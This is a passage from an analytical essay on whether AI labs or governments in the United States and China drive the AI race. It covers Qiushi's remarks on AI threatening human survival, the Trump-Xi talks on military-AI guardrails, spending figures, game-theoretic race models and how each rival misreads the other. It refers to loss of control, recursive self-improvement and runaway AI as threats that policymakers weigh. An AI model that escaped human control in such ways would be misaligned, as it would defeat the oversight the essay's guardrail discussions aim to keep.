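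The essay also serves a diplomatic purpose. Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for unilateral export controls and for small clubs that bypass the United Nations, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had recently set up in Shanghai. A danger that no country can handle alone is a good argument for an organization based in China and against American chip controls. But deepfakes and attacks on power grids would have supported the same argument, and would have been less awkward to raise for a government that wants AI in every industry. Because the diplomacy didn't require the sentence about survival, it is somewhat more likely that the author or the editors meant it.

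### A journal's view or a change of policy

jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The outlet matters to his point as much as the wording. In January, Zeng had described catastrophic loss of control, but as a scientist answering questions. *Qiushi* exists to explain the Party's thinking to its officials, who read it for hints about what they may safely say and do.

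Others read the passage as the journal's own view and see no change of policy, and the essay gives them some support. It bases its recommendations on Xi's speech at Shanghai's AI conference in July, which Qing Yuan calls a fundamental guide. In the parts quoted, Xi speaks more mildly, saying that AI brings huge opportunities and "governance challenges" and that countries should strengthen their awareness of risk. Qing Yuan does not attribute the sentence about human survival to Xi or to any Party document. The byline gives no post or institution, so readers cannot tell how senior the author is.

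On 27 November, after the summit, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), which kept the sentence word for word. Someone in authority could have had the sentence removed in the intervening 11 days, but apparently no one did. This shows that the idea is now acceptable in official writing. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership shares the idea, because the same publishing house had told officials in June that AI has no will of its own.

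### From the White House to Shenzhen

When Xi and Trump discussed AI in Washington on 24 September, Xi urged that the technology remain "under human control" while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments were closer in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first dialogue on AI, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. They then agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

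The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Even if Xi did agree, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, was still using the ordinary Chinese word for AI eight weeks later, in November.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. They also discussed tariffs, farm exports, oil shipments and an extension of their trade truce. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting.

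*Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (Ordoñez, 2026) reports that Trump took no formal questions in China. In Washington on 20 November, he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He also joked about his own name for the technology, saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and so at least acknowledged some danger. Two months earlier, he had told the United Nations that whoever wins super intelligence wins.

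Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the only specific guardrail when he told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said, "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Trump defines "SI" to cover all AI, so Bessent's statement may not be specifically about machines smarter than people.

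Neither leader has to expect a takeoff to make an agreement like this. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and a general can want human control simply because today's software seems unreliable. The wording Bessent gave is broader, covering all major military action, but vaguer. For example, a drone operator who approves hundreds of targets an hour is "involved" in each decision. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

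Nearly all of these details come from the American side. jacquesthibs found that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Chinese summaries of summits are often brief, so this doesn't show that Xi disputes Bessent's account. But Trump and Bessent had just returned from a long trip and wanted achievements to report. Until Beijing publishes the same commitment, it is safer to treat "joint guardrails" as an intention than as an agreement.

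### Does Beijing now worry more than its labs?

American labs have usually been more alarmed about takeoff than their government. In China, the government may now be more alarmed than the labs, at least in public. In September, *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) concluded that Chinese labs were not writing essays on the dangers of AI like those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) found Chinese technology bosses and political leaders equally discreet about AI developing out of control. Two months later, a Party journal had discussed that danger openly, but most lab leaders still had not.

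There are exceptions. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned in November that self-improving AI would make human oversight harder. A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a widely read blog post on 13 September, the day Chen's essay appeared. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates Liu's prediction that within six months to a year AI would probably match Liu's own work, writing the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips. Liu carried on, reasoning that other companies would build such AI anyway. But Liu's main fear was that a few companies, above all Anthropic, would control the most advanced AI, which could happen even if AI always did what its owners wanted.

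Chinese labs are still well ahead of the state in expecting a takeoff, which is different from worrying about one. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would explain their calm, since a lab that expects self-improvement to level off near human ability has less reason to fear losing control. But Liang and Wu have both described AI that would go beyond human level, which fits this explanation poorly.

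The Chinese state has so far done little to suggest that it expects a takeoff. Z.ai has committed about 20 billion yuan to recursive self-improvement, whereas Beijing has promised laws and standards without disclosing their contents, and its main AI targets still concern adoption. Chen, the official with the most power to act on a fear of runaway AI, put political rumours first. Alarm about AI is now more open in one influential journal than among most Chinese lab leaders, but the usual gap between what the labs and the government believe about takeoff remains.

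Both sides may also have reasons to hide what they think. A Chinese founder who warned that the company's product might threaten human survival would risk having regulators delay it, and could not lobby for preferred rules as freely as American executives can. Liu cut short one passage of the blog post for fear that censors would block it. *Qiushi*'s editors run much less risk by discussing the subject, and now that they have done so, lab leaders may feel safer discussing it too.

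## Whether labs or states drive the race

By late 2026 officials in both countries sounded more worried about AI, but their labs still expected much more from a takeoff. That difference might explain who sets the pace. The argument for lab-driven racing, in which companies' decisions and money set the pace, has three premises:

- Labs expect a faster takeoff than their governments do.
- Whoever thinks a takeoff more likely will pay more to be first.
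- A government that expects little from a takeoff neither races towards one nor restrains the labs.

Since 2024, there has been strong evidence that US labs expect more from AI than their government does. In China, the difference was hard to see before 2025, as most founders then treated AGI as an endpoint. It has become clearer since Liang and Tang began to discuss AI that improves itself. The evidence for the premises about money and restraint is weaker.

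### When speed is worth its price

Beliefs about takeoff could decide who races. Suppose extra speed has drawbacks equal to 5 units of value and raises an actor's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. Being first is worth 100 units if a takeoff happens and nothing extra if it doesn't, so the extra speed is worth an average of 20 units in a takeoff. An actor that sees a 25% chance of takeoff expects to gain 5 units, which only offsets the drawbacks. Extra speed is therefore worthwhile only for an actor that puts the chance above 25%.

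Suppose faster AI development is worth 20 if takeoff happens and nothing if it doesn't, and costs between 2 and 10. A lab that puts the chance of takeoff at 50% expects to gain 10, so it pays to go faster. A government that puts the chance at 10% expects to gain only 2, so it doesn't. It would still support any measure that sped up development as much for less than 2. Faster permits for data centres, which Biden and Trump both ordered, cost little enough to appeal to such a government.

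Spending is an imperfect guide to belief, as the same numbers illustrate. A government that cares about military power as well as profit might value the prize at 300. Its threshold would then be about 8%, so it would race even at 10%. But a government that fully shared the lab's forecast might let the lab pay. If the lab's money already bought 15 of the 20 points, the government would pay 5 for the last five points, which are worth only 2.5 to an actor at 50%.

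### A government that changes its mind

A government that raised its estimate of the chance of a takeoff from 10% to 50% might not start racing, because it would also take the dangers of a takeoff more seriously. Suppose that in a takeoff, extra speed improves the chance of winning, a benefit worth 20, but makes a loss of control more likely, an average harm of 30. Slowing the labs would then have a net benefit of 10 if a takeoff happened. Suppose also that slowing them has a downside of 3 for the government. At 10%, the expected benefit of slowing the labs is only 1, so the government leaves them alone. At 50%, the expected benefit is 5, so it slows them. If the average harm were 5 instead of 30, the same change in its estimate would lead the government to speed the labs up.

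Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a model in which two states can each race or pause, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. States race more readily when they are certain that superintelligence is possible, and pause more readily when they think losing control would be very costly. A converted government would probably hold both beliefs, so its conversion alone doesn't determine whether it will race or pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds a reason to slow down, predicting that faster development will leave less time for safety research at each level of capability.

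Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe will not slow the race. An AI disaster would hurt the country that came second as much as the one that came first, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect a country's choice between leading and following. Fear can even speed up the race if a government thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%, and puts the harm from a disaster at 100 units, then getting there first is worth an extra 20 units, which Tan calls the "saviour premium".

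The two models differ mainly in what they assume the rival would do. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy the AI regardless, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model both states can stop. A government that comes to believe in takeoff therefore has most reason to slow down if it thinks its rival would do the same.

### Why information can raise the danger

Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their race works as follows:

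1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success falls as "enmity" rises, to 0.5 at half enmity and to 0, the same as a disaster, at full enmity.

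With a maximum capability of 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as cutting corners, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

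More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams can't tell where they stand, because they then gain little on average by cutting corners. A leader that can see a rival close behind, however, has to cut corners to stay in front. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

The table also suggests that a race between states need not be much safer than one between companies. If two bitterly hostile governments replaced five mildly hostile companies, and each team knew its own and the others' capabilities, the risk would fall only from 45% to 42%. Having fewer teams lowers the risk, but their greater hostility nearly cancels that benefit.

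In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If, for example, profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both keep pace with safety research, both do better by pacing when racing adds a disaster risk of more than 10% a year. Each firm still has a reason to pull ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which either racing or pacing can last.

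In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can't respond to anything they learn later. METR's assessment of Anthropic could hinder or help pacing, because it told rivals how quickly the company was moving but is also the kind of evidence that an agreement to slow down would need.

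### Firms and states as separate players

The argument that labs drive the race depends on firms and governments being separate players with different beliefs, and none of these models has both features. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that the two countries share the same perceptions and that each guides its own firms. Tan allows unequal beliefs, but about safety rather than takeoff. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also treats the United States and China as single players. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concerns deals between firms, and lists as an open problem that government programmes could bypass these deals.

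In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, some participants play the American and Chinese governments and others play companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games. The companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments were slow and mostly reacted to the previous generation of AI. Later in the game, companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

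This is consistent with labs starting the race and states later taking it over. But the findings are the recollections of three people who ran the games, and under the rules, everyone wanted transformative AI. The games are better evidence of informed people's expectations about governments than of what governments will do.

### Who pays

In the United States, companies fund nearly all AI development. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, puts private American investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024 and federal spending on AI research at $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Private investment has since grown much larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had about $410 billion in capital spending in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend up to about $740 billion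 that year, though not all of it is for AI.

Future commitments are even larger. By late October, the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Companies can't easily cancel such contracts, so the contracts are better evidence than speeches of what the companies expect.

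Webster also says that a government that accepted the labs' forecast would put AGI ahead of every other long-term investment in national security, and might scrap its next fighter jet or attack submarine to pay for it. Trump, by contrast, did not ask for new money in his June 2026 order on AI security.

Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba's capital spending from July to September 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60% from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Part of the increase reflects higher component prices, which don't speed up AI development. Tencent's capital spending was 65.1 billion yuan, 凤凰网 reported. At that rate, the two companies would spend about $69 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four American companies planned.

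The Chinese state contributes more than Washington does, but Chinese companies may still spend more than the state on frontier AI. The Bank of China's plan for 1 trillion yuan over five years averages 200 billion a year. As ChinaTalk points out, the plan includes loans, bonds and insurance, and state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to risky research. Alibaba alone spent 118 billion yuan in two quarters, an annual rate of about 236 billion. This comparison leaves out other state support for AI, including a $47 billion fund for the chip industry. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that about 80% of the competition for Chinese industrial support takes place at the local level, where national totals can miss it.

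### Racing for revenue

Labs might spend this much even if nobody in them expected a takeoff. In the threshold example, if speed also brought in 5 in ordinary revenue, it would pay for itself even with a 0% chance of takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race because a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's capability rises, and there is no special prize for reaching AGI.

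In one version of Abraham and colleagues' model, each round has some chance of producing AGI, and countries also earn money from lesser AI until then. The less likely AGI is in any round, the more whether countries race depends on these earnings. If moving faster earns more in the meantime, even countries that think AGI is far away will accelerate.

Alibaba fits this explanation well. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said spending on computing should pay for itself within three years. That would require customers but not superintelligence. The company's AI labs and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, but losses of this size need not be a bet on superintelligence either. 凤凰网 reports that a year earlier Alibaba had burned 35 billion yuan in a single quarter on a price war over food delivery. Chinese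 internet companies will evidently accept huge losses just to gain market share.

Revenue explains the behavior of other labs less well. Liang has passed up profit at DeepSeek, and Z.ai has committed most of its new money to what it calls recursive self-improvement. Lin Junyang says American labs devote far more computing power to future models than Alibaba does. A lab that cared only about this year's revenue probably wouldn't invest so heavily in future models, though one that cared about revenue in three years might.

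People who expect a takeoff often depend on money from companies that need not expect one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google help pay for the chips and data centres that Amodei and Altman need, and expected sales are reason enough for them to do so. Webster observes that lab leaders would keep the advantages of moving first even if AI spread slowly. So belief in a takeoff probably explains why some labs aim to automate research, while expected revenue explains much of the scale of spending. The premise that believers pay more for speed is only partly right, because people with no view on takeoff are paying too.

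### What governments control

A government that is sceptical of an AI takeoff may still race to develop AI or restrain it. The US and Chinese governments have each done both, for reasons that don't depend on a takeoff. Washington sped up permits to compete with China and restricted chips for military reasons. Beijing promoted AI for economic growth and licensed chatbots for political control.

The premise holds up better in a weaker form, which is that a government that expects little from a takeoff will not race or impose restraints because of one. The best evidence is from September 2026, when the labs asked Washington for help slowing down and got a voluntary accord with no commitment about pace. The administration also had an economic reason to leave the labs alone. CSIS calculates that without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have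 grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

Chips give governments their strongest influence over the pace of AI development. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

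Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm if it hopes to change the rule, but Alibaba gave similar evidence against its own interest. On the day the rule took effect, Wu told investors that new export controls on computing power would affect next year's products. He cut the cloud revenue growth target from 50% to between 30% and 45%, and said the company might reduce its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Alibaba's American shares rose more than 3% in premarket trading but closed down 1.26%.

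If these accounts are right, the US government may have the most influence of any government over how fast Chinese labs move. That influence could fade, since Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips and plans to start mass-producing a chip three times as powerful as its current one in early 2027. The rule is also only weak evidence that Washington expects a takeoff. The government gives up little by imposing it, so even a government that put the chance of a takeoff at 10% could favour it.

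Beijing has an advantage in electricity. China generated almost a third of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS. State-owned companies run its grid, so Beijing could direct a great deal of electricity to AI. But electricity is of limited use to a lab that can't get enough chips, and the adoption targets in AI Plus don't require the largest data centres.

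### The chance of a government-led project

Washington could still take over AI development from the labs. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that makes teams working on better algorithms and model designs ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. The experts gave a higher chance (40%) than the forecasters (28%).

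| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Several labs in a government-led consortium | 14% |
| One private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company nationalized partway through | 4% |
| A company that the government compels by law | 3% |

The participants were very unsure, giving an average range of 11% to 61%. Historical comparisons suggested a higher figure. The government had led 78% of the American megaprojects in the organizers' data set, but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. The forecasting site Metaculus, which asked a somewhat different question, put the chance of a government project at 13%.

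Four participants thought such an AI might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan to build one. Another suspected that a faster research team would not impress officials much, and that they would wait for a more dramatic ability. The administration's quick response to Mythos's hacking ability supports this suspicion. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a government-led project has very little time to start.

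The 34% also leaves out many ways for the state to gain control. A project counted toward it only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. If the president received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company kept the model, the project would count as private. A project would also count as private if the government took the model only after the company had finished it. Three participants thought this more likely than a project the government led from the start.

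## How the United States and China read each other's intentions

Companies set most of the pace of AI development in the United States and much of it in China. Either country can therefore misjudge how fast the other is moving, and why, if it watches only the other's government or only its labs. This mistake is easy to make when a country's labs and government hold different beliefs, because foreigners who hear one side may take its view for the whole country's. Qian suggests in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Shanghai, for example, has an "AGI Bar" that advertises itself as being "all about bubbles" and is not part of a national race.

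### Seeing one actor where there are many

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis hypothesized that governments see other states as more centralized and coordinated than those states are. Officials usually see another government's decision but not the debate that led to it, and they look for a single purpose behind it, even though they know that no single purpose would explain their own policies.

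They also tend to mistake the people they talk to for the whole government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought Japan was preparing to intervene in Siberia even without American consent. Their ambassadors had spoken mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so.

The American views on AI that are most prominent abroad are probably those of the labs, which publish essays and forecasts in English. Foreign analysts of China spend much of their time translating state plans and comparing them line by line. From these sources, an outsider can easily overestimate how convinced the United States is of a takeoff and underestimate how convinced China is.

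### A lab's ambition and a state's policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck". The commission added in the same sentence that the leader varied by technology, so this was not a finding about AGI. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence for a Chinese race "threadbare".

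One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", so America had to get there first. His "everyone" included both DeepSeek and the Chinese government. By then Liang had said plainly that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI, but the Chinese leadership had mentioned general AI in only one sentence, in 2023, and its ministries had used the term mostly for chatbots. Kuiken could still be right that America should be first, since a private Chinese lab's success might benefit the Chinese state. But DeepSeek's ambition was not evidence of a Chinese crash programme that America had to match.

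The same confusion is possible over Kimi K3, a large open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, around the time of Xi's speech at Shanghai's AI conference. DigiChina, introducing a forum on the speech, called the release "seemingly coordinated". It may have been, but a company also has its own reasons to launch a product while the world's press is writing about Chinese AI. Even if Moonshot and the state agreed on the date, that would not mean the state had decided what Moonshot should build.

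Anthropic's *2028* (2026) deliberately treats Chinese labs and the Communist Party as one competitor. It refers to "the CCP's AI efforts" and describes the labs as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the Party would have had first access to its hacking abilities. This is a good reason to consider lab and state together when asking who could use a finished model, but it is a poor guide to who decides how fast the labs go, which is what matters for predicting a race.

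A reader in Beijing could likewise mistake Anthropic's views for the US government's. The company sets out what America and its allies should do, but less than three months before it published these recommendations, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products.

### Adoption talk and the country's aims

Dean Ball told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that he was relieved Beijing did not seem convinced of AGI, but that the relief might not last. He explained that a country persuaded late has to pay more to catch up. If its leaders also feel far behind, Ball thought, dangerous outcomes were very possible.

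Ball also thought the two countries believed they were in different races. He called the obsession with AGI a peculiarly "Anglo" phenomenon that happens to suit American strengths in cloud computing and finance. China seemed more interested in robots, self-driving cars and cheap sensors, which suit its factories. Jervis considered this kind of difference especially hard to see. A country may know that another is its rival and still not notice that the other is pursuing a different goal.

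Kyle Chan made a similar distinction in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (June 2026), describing China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He added that some Chinese founders talk about AGI, but it is mostly not their overriding goal.

Kimi K3 came out a month later. On ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid". Americans had thought they were pulling further ahead, until Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and then K3 shattered "that illusion". The Wire China blames the shock on analysts who had treated Beijing's focus on deployment as a sign that China was not interested in AGI.

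That is probably only part of the explanation. Zakaria was describing a belief about the size and quality of models, which Americans could have formed from benchmarks and chip counts without reading any Chinese policy. Chan's account of the government is also still fairly plausible after K3, because a lab can approach the frontier without the state asking it to. It is a mistake to infer what the labs can do from what the government wants. The same objection applies to Ball's relief, which is justified only if Chinese labs need a convinced government to move quickly.

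### Silence and progress

Qian warns that Western analysts are "listening for language that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use". Qian's main examples are the Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax, which automated parts of their research without mentioning recursive self-improvement.

Qian also concludes that if Beijing ever does decide to race, it will not rush to build the software-based system that American labs imagine. On this view, the race might start with an order to put robots in factories and collect their data, and Americans who wait for Chinese leaders to talk about self-improving code could miss it.

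Qian recommends tracking capabilities instead of public statements. This would show how far a lab has progressed, but not who wanted that progress. Public statements are also becoming more useful than they were when Qian wrote, because Tang and other Chinese lab leaders now discuss self-improvement openly.

Americans could overreact to this new openness. Jervis thought that people can absorb contrary facts one at a time without changing their minds, but are more likely to reconsider when the facts arrive together. The Shanghai institute's paper and MiniMax's coding figure came five months apart and were easy to overlook. An American who first took notice in the summer of 2026 might conclude that China had suddenly begun to race, even though some of the work was almost a year old.

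Chinese analysts could also be misled by American silence about AGI. The American Action Plan of July 2025 did not contain the term "AGI", even though American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other capital.

### Commercial building and mobilization

The American build-out could look to Beijing like preparation for war. American officials speak of an arms race, offer federal land for data centres and speed up permits for power plants. Chan cited estimates that spending on data centres and computing in the United States would reach at least $1 trillion in 2027.

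David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, pointed out that most of the money comes from large technology companies, which are moving revenue from advertising and other businesses into data centres. He guessed that the free cash flow of a few of them exceeds what Beijing can currently put into data centres. Edelman thinks talk of a race is often a "rationalization" of American policy and does not drive most of it, whereas in China the idea is more "baked into the dynamic". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke go further in The Wire China, arguing that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it.

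Americans have also misread Chinese spending. The state's AI "megaproject" was a set of research grants, but as ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out, the name suggested something like a giant computing cluster.

A huge build-out of data centres is weak evidence that a state is racing to AGI if commercial competition would probably produce one too. Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance that a rival state is racing and an 80% chance that its companies are only competing for customers. The analyst thinks a build-out is 90% likely in a state race and 80% likely under purely commercial competition. In 1,000 such cases, 200 would be state races, 180 of them with a build-out, and 800 would be commercial, 640 of them with a build-out. State races would therefore account for 180 of the 820 build-outs, or 22%, so seeing a build-out should raise the analyst's estimate only from 20% to 22%.

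Suppose instead that the state takes chips from several companies and puts them into one programme. If this is 40% likely in a state race and 2% likely in a commercial one, it happens in 80 of the 200 state races and 16 of the 800 commercial ones. Seeing it should raise the analyst's estimate of the chance of a state race from 20% to 83%. About 25 independent build-outs would be needed to justify as large a change, and data centres from the same boom are not independent. Not seeing it would lower the estimate only to about 13%, since most state races would not involve such a step either.

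Jervis gives a wartime example of the same problem. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the blockade into the Atlantic, and the course seemed to confirm it. But the ships were on their way to invade Norway, which required the same course at first.

### Signs that would tell a rival more

The useful signs are those that a commercial boom would be unlikely to produce. Chan's tests for China include two of them, pooled computing and closed models. This table covers both signs for China and the United States, along with a third, state command of the labs, as of early December 2026.

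| Sign of a state race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The state pools computing power | Companies build or rent their own | A national network shares spare capacity; the five-year plan proposes only to study very large clusters |
| Labs become secretive | Leading models were already closed; OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted their findings on cryptography | Labs still release strong open models; Beijing has reportedly considered limits on exporting the best |
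| The state commands the labs | Testing is voluntary; the NSA reportedly asked for a pause in one field | Officials have reportedly restricted some DeepSeek staff; no public order says what labs must train |

None of these signs amounts to a state race in either country, and the same sign can mean different things in each. Closed models are weak evidence of Washington's intentions, because American companies keep models closed to make money from them. In China, where labs built their reputations on open models, a sudden end to publication would be more surprising, but it could also have a commercial cause. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary and that investors doubt whether open ones can earn enough.

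Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the long uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. The Cold War powers could eventually count each other's missiles, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it sits in code, data and private computing clusters. Companies also lead the work, so their decisions could start a crisis that no government intended. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. A government could learn a good deal from these measures about how much a rival is building, but less about why, unless they revealed that the chips of several companies had moved to one site under one authority.

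### American AGI claims in Chinese eyes

The "AI 2027" scenario reached Chinese readers within a day of its release in April 2025. The news sites The Paper and Sina Finance carried an article with a timeline in which AI learns to improve itself in June 2027 and AGI arrives in July. The timeline left out everything about China. In the original, Beijing gathers its AI research around one company and Chinese spies steal an American model. People who read only the article didn't learn what some Americans expected of China, which they would need to know to understand Washington's worries about theft.

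Discussion was freer on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread on the scenario drew about 155,000 views in a few days. Some contributors called the scenario half science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. One linked it to an "AGI Manhattan" consensus around OpenAI, while another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had done well. In the scenario, China "wakes up" to AGI in mid-2026, and a blogger on Tencent News asked whether it hadn't woken up already. Most of the early coverage had few readers, and none of it shows what officials thought.

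The more prominent Chinese commentators have tended to see American interest in AGI as impractical. According to Qian, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei says Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. This view overlooks the American labs' practical goal of selling AI that can do most office work.

Chinese security experts seem to pay more attention to what American models can do. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote after the release of Mythos that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also singled out Mythos as a hacking threat rather than a step towards AGI.

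Scholars in Beijing have studied the American path more closely. In June 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection on AI in the two countries. In it, Lu Chuanying compares their "different roads" to AGI. The title of Lu's essay implies that China is on a road to AGI, which is closer to Qian's view than to Chan's.

The American commission that called for a Manhattan Project can only advise, and neither Biden nor Trump set up such a programme. But because the call came from an official body and used the language of a race, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for American policy, repeating the Allies' mistake about Motono.

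### Why governments cannot simply ask

Rival governments could in principle clear up these misunderstandings by telling each other what they expect, but Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why they often can't. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of the $100 gives both that much. If they agreed the odds were even, each would expect $30, and many divisions would suit both. The same reasoning applies to an AI race if the winner takes everything.

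Both countries would therefore gain from an honest comparison of their strength, but each would gain even more by misleading the other. Announcements that are easy to make don't help, because every state would sound determined if doing so won concessions. Officials discount the labs' forecasts for much the same reason.

A government that is behind in AI may want to seem uninterested in AGI so that its rival doesn't hurry, while one that wants to deter a challenger may exaggerate its lead. When Chinese officials and state media call American export controls futile, Anthropic thinks they are probably trying to influence Washington. It puts more trust in Chinese executives, who say the shortage of chips is holding them back. But one of the executives it cites also dismissed the worry that imported chips would slow China's own chipmakers. He or she seems to have been trying to influence Beijing,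 which has limited imports because of that worry.

A government that misreads a rival can also help bring about the behaviour it expects. Edelman wonders whether American restrictions strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted China to make all its own chips. Anthropic replies to this kind of argument that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls. Both could be right, because a programme that starts for domestic reasons can later grow for foreign ones. Jervis would expect Americans to underrate the foreign reasons, since governments usually attribute a rival's unwelcome behaviour to its own motives and overlook its fear of them.

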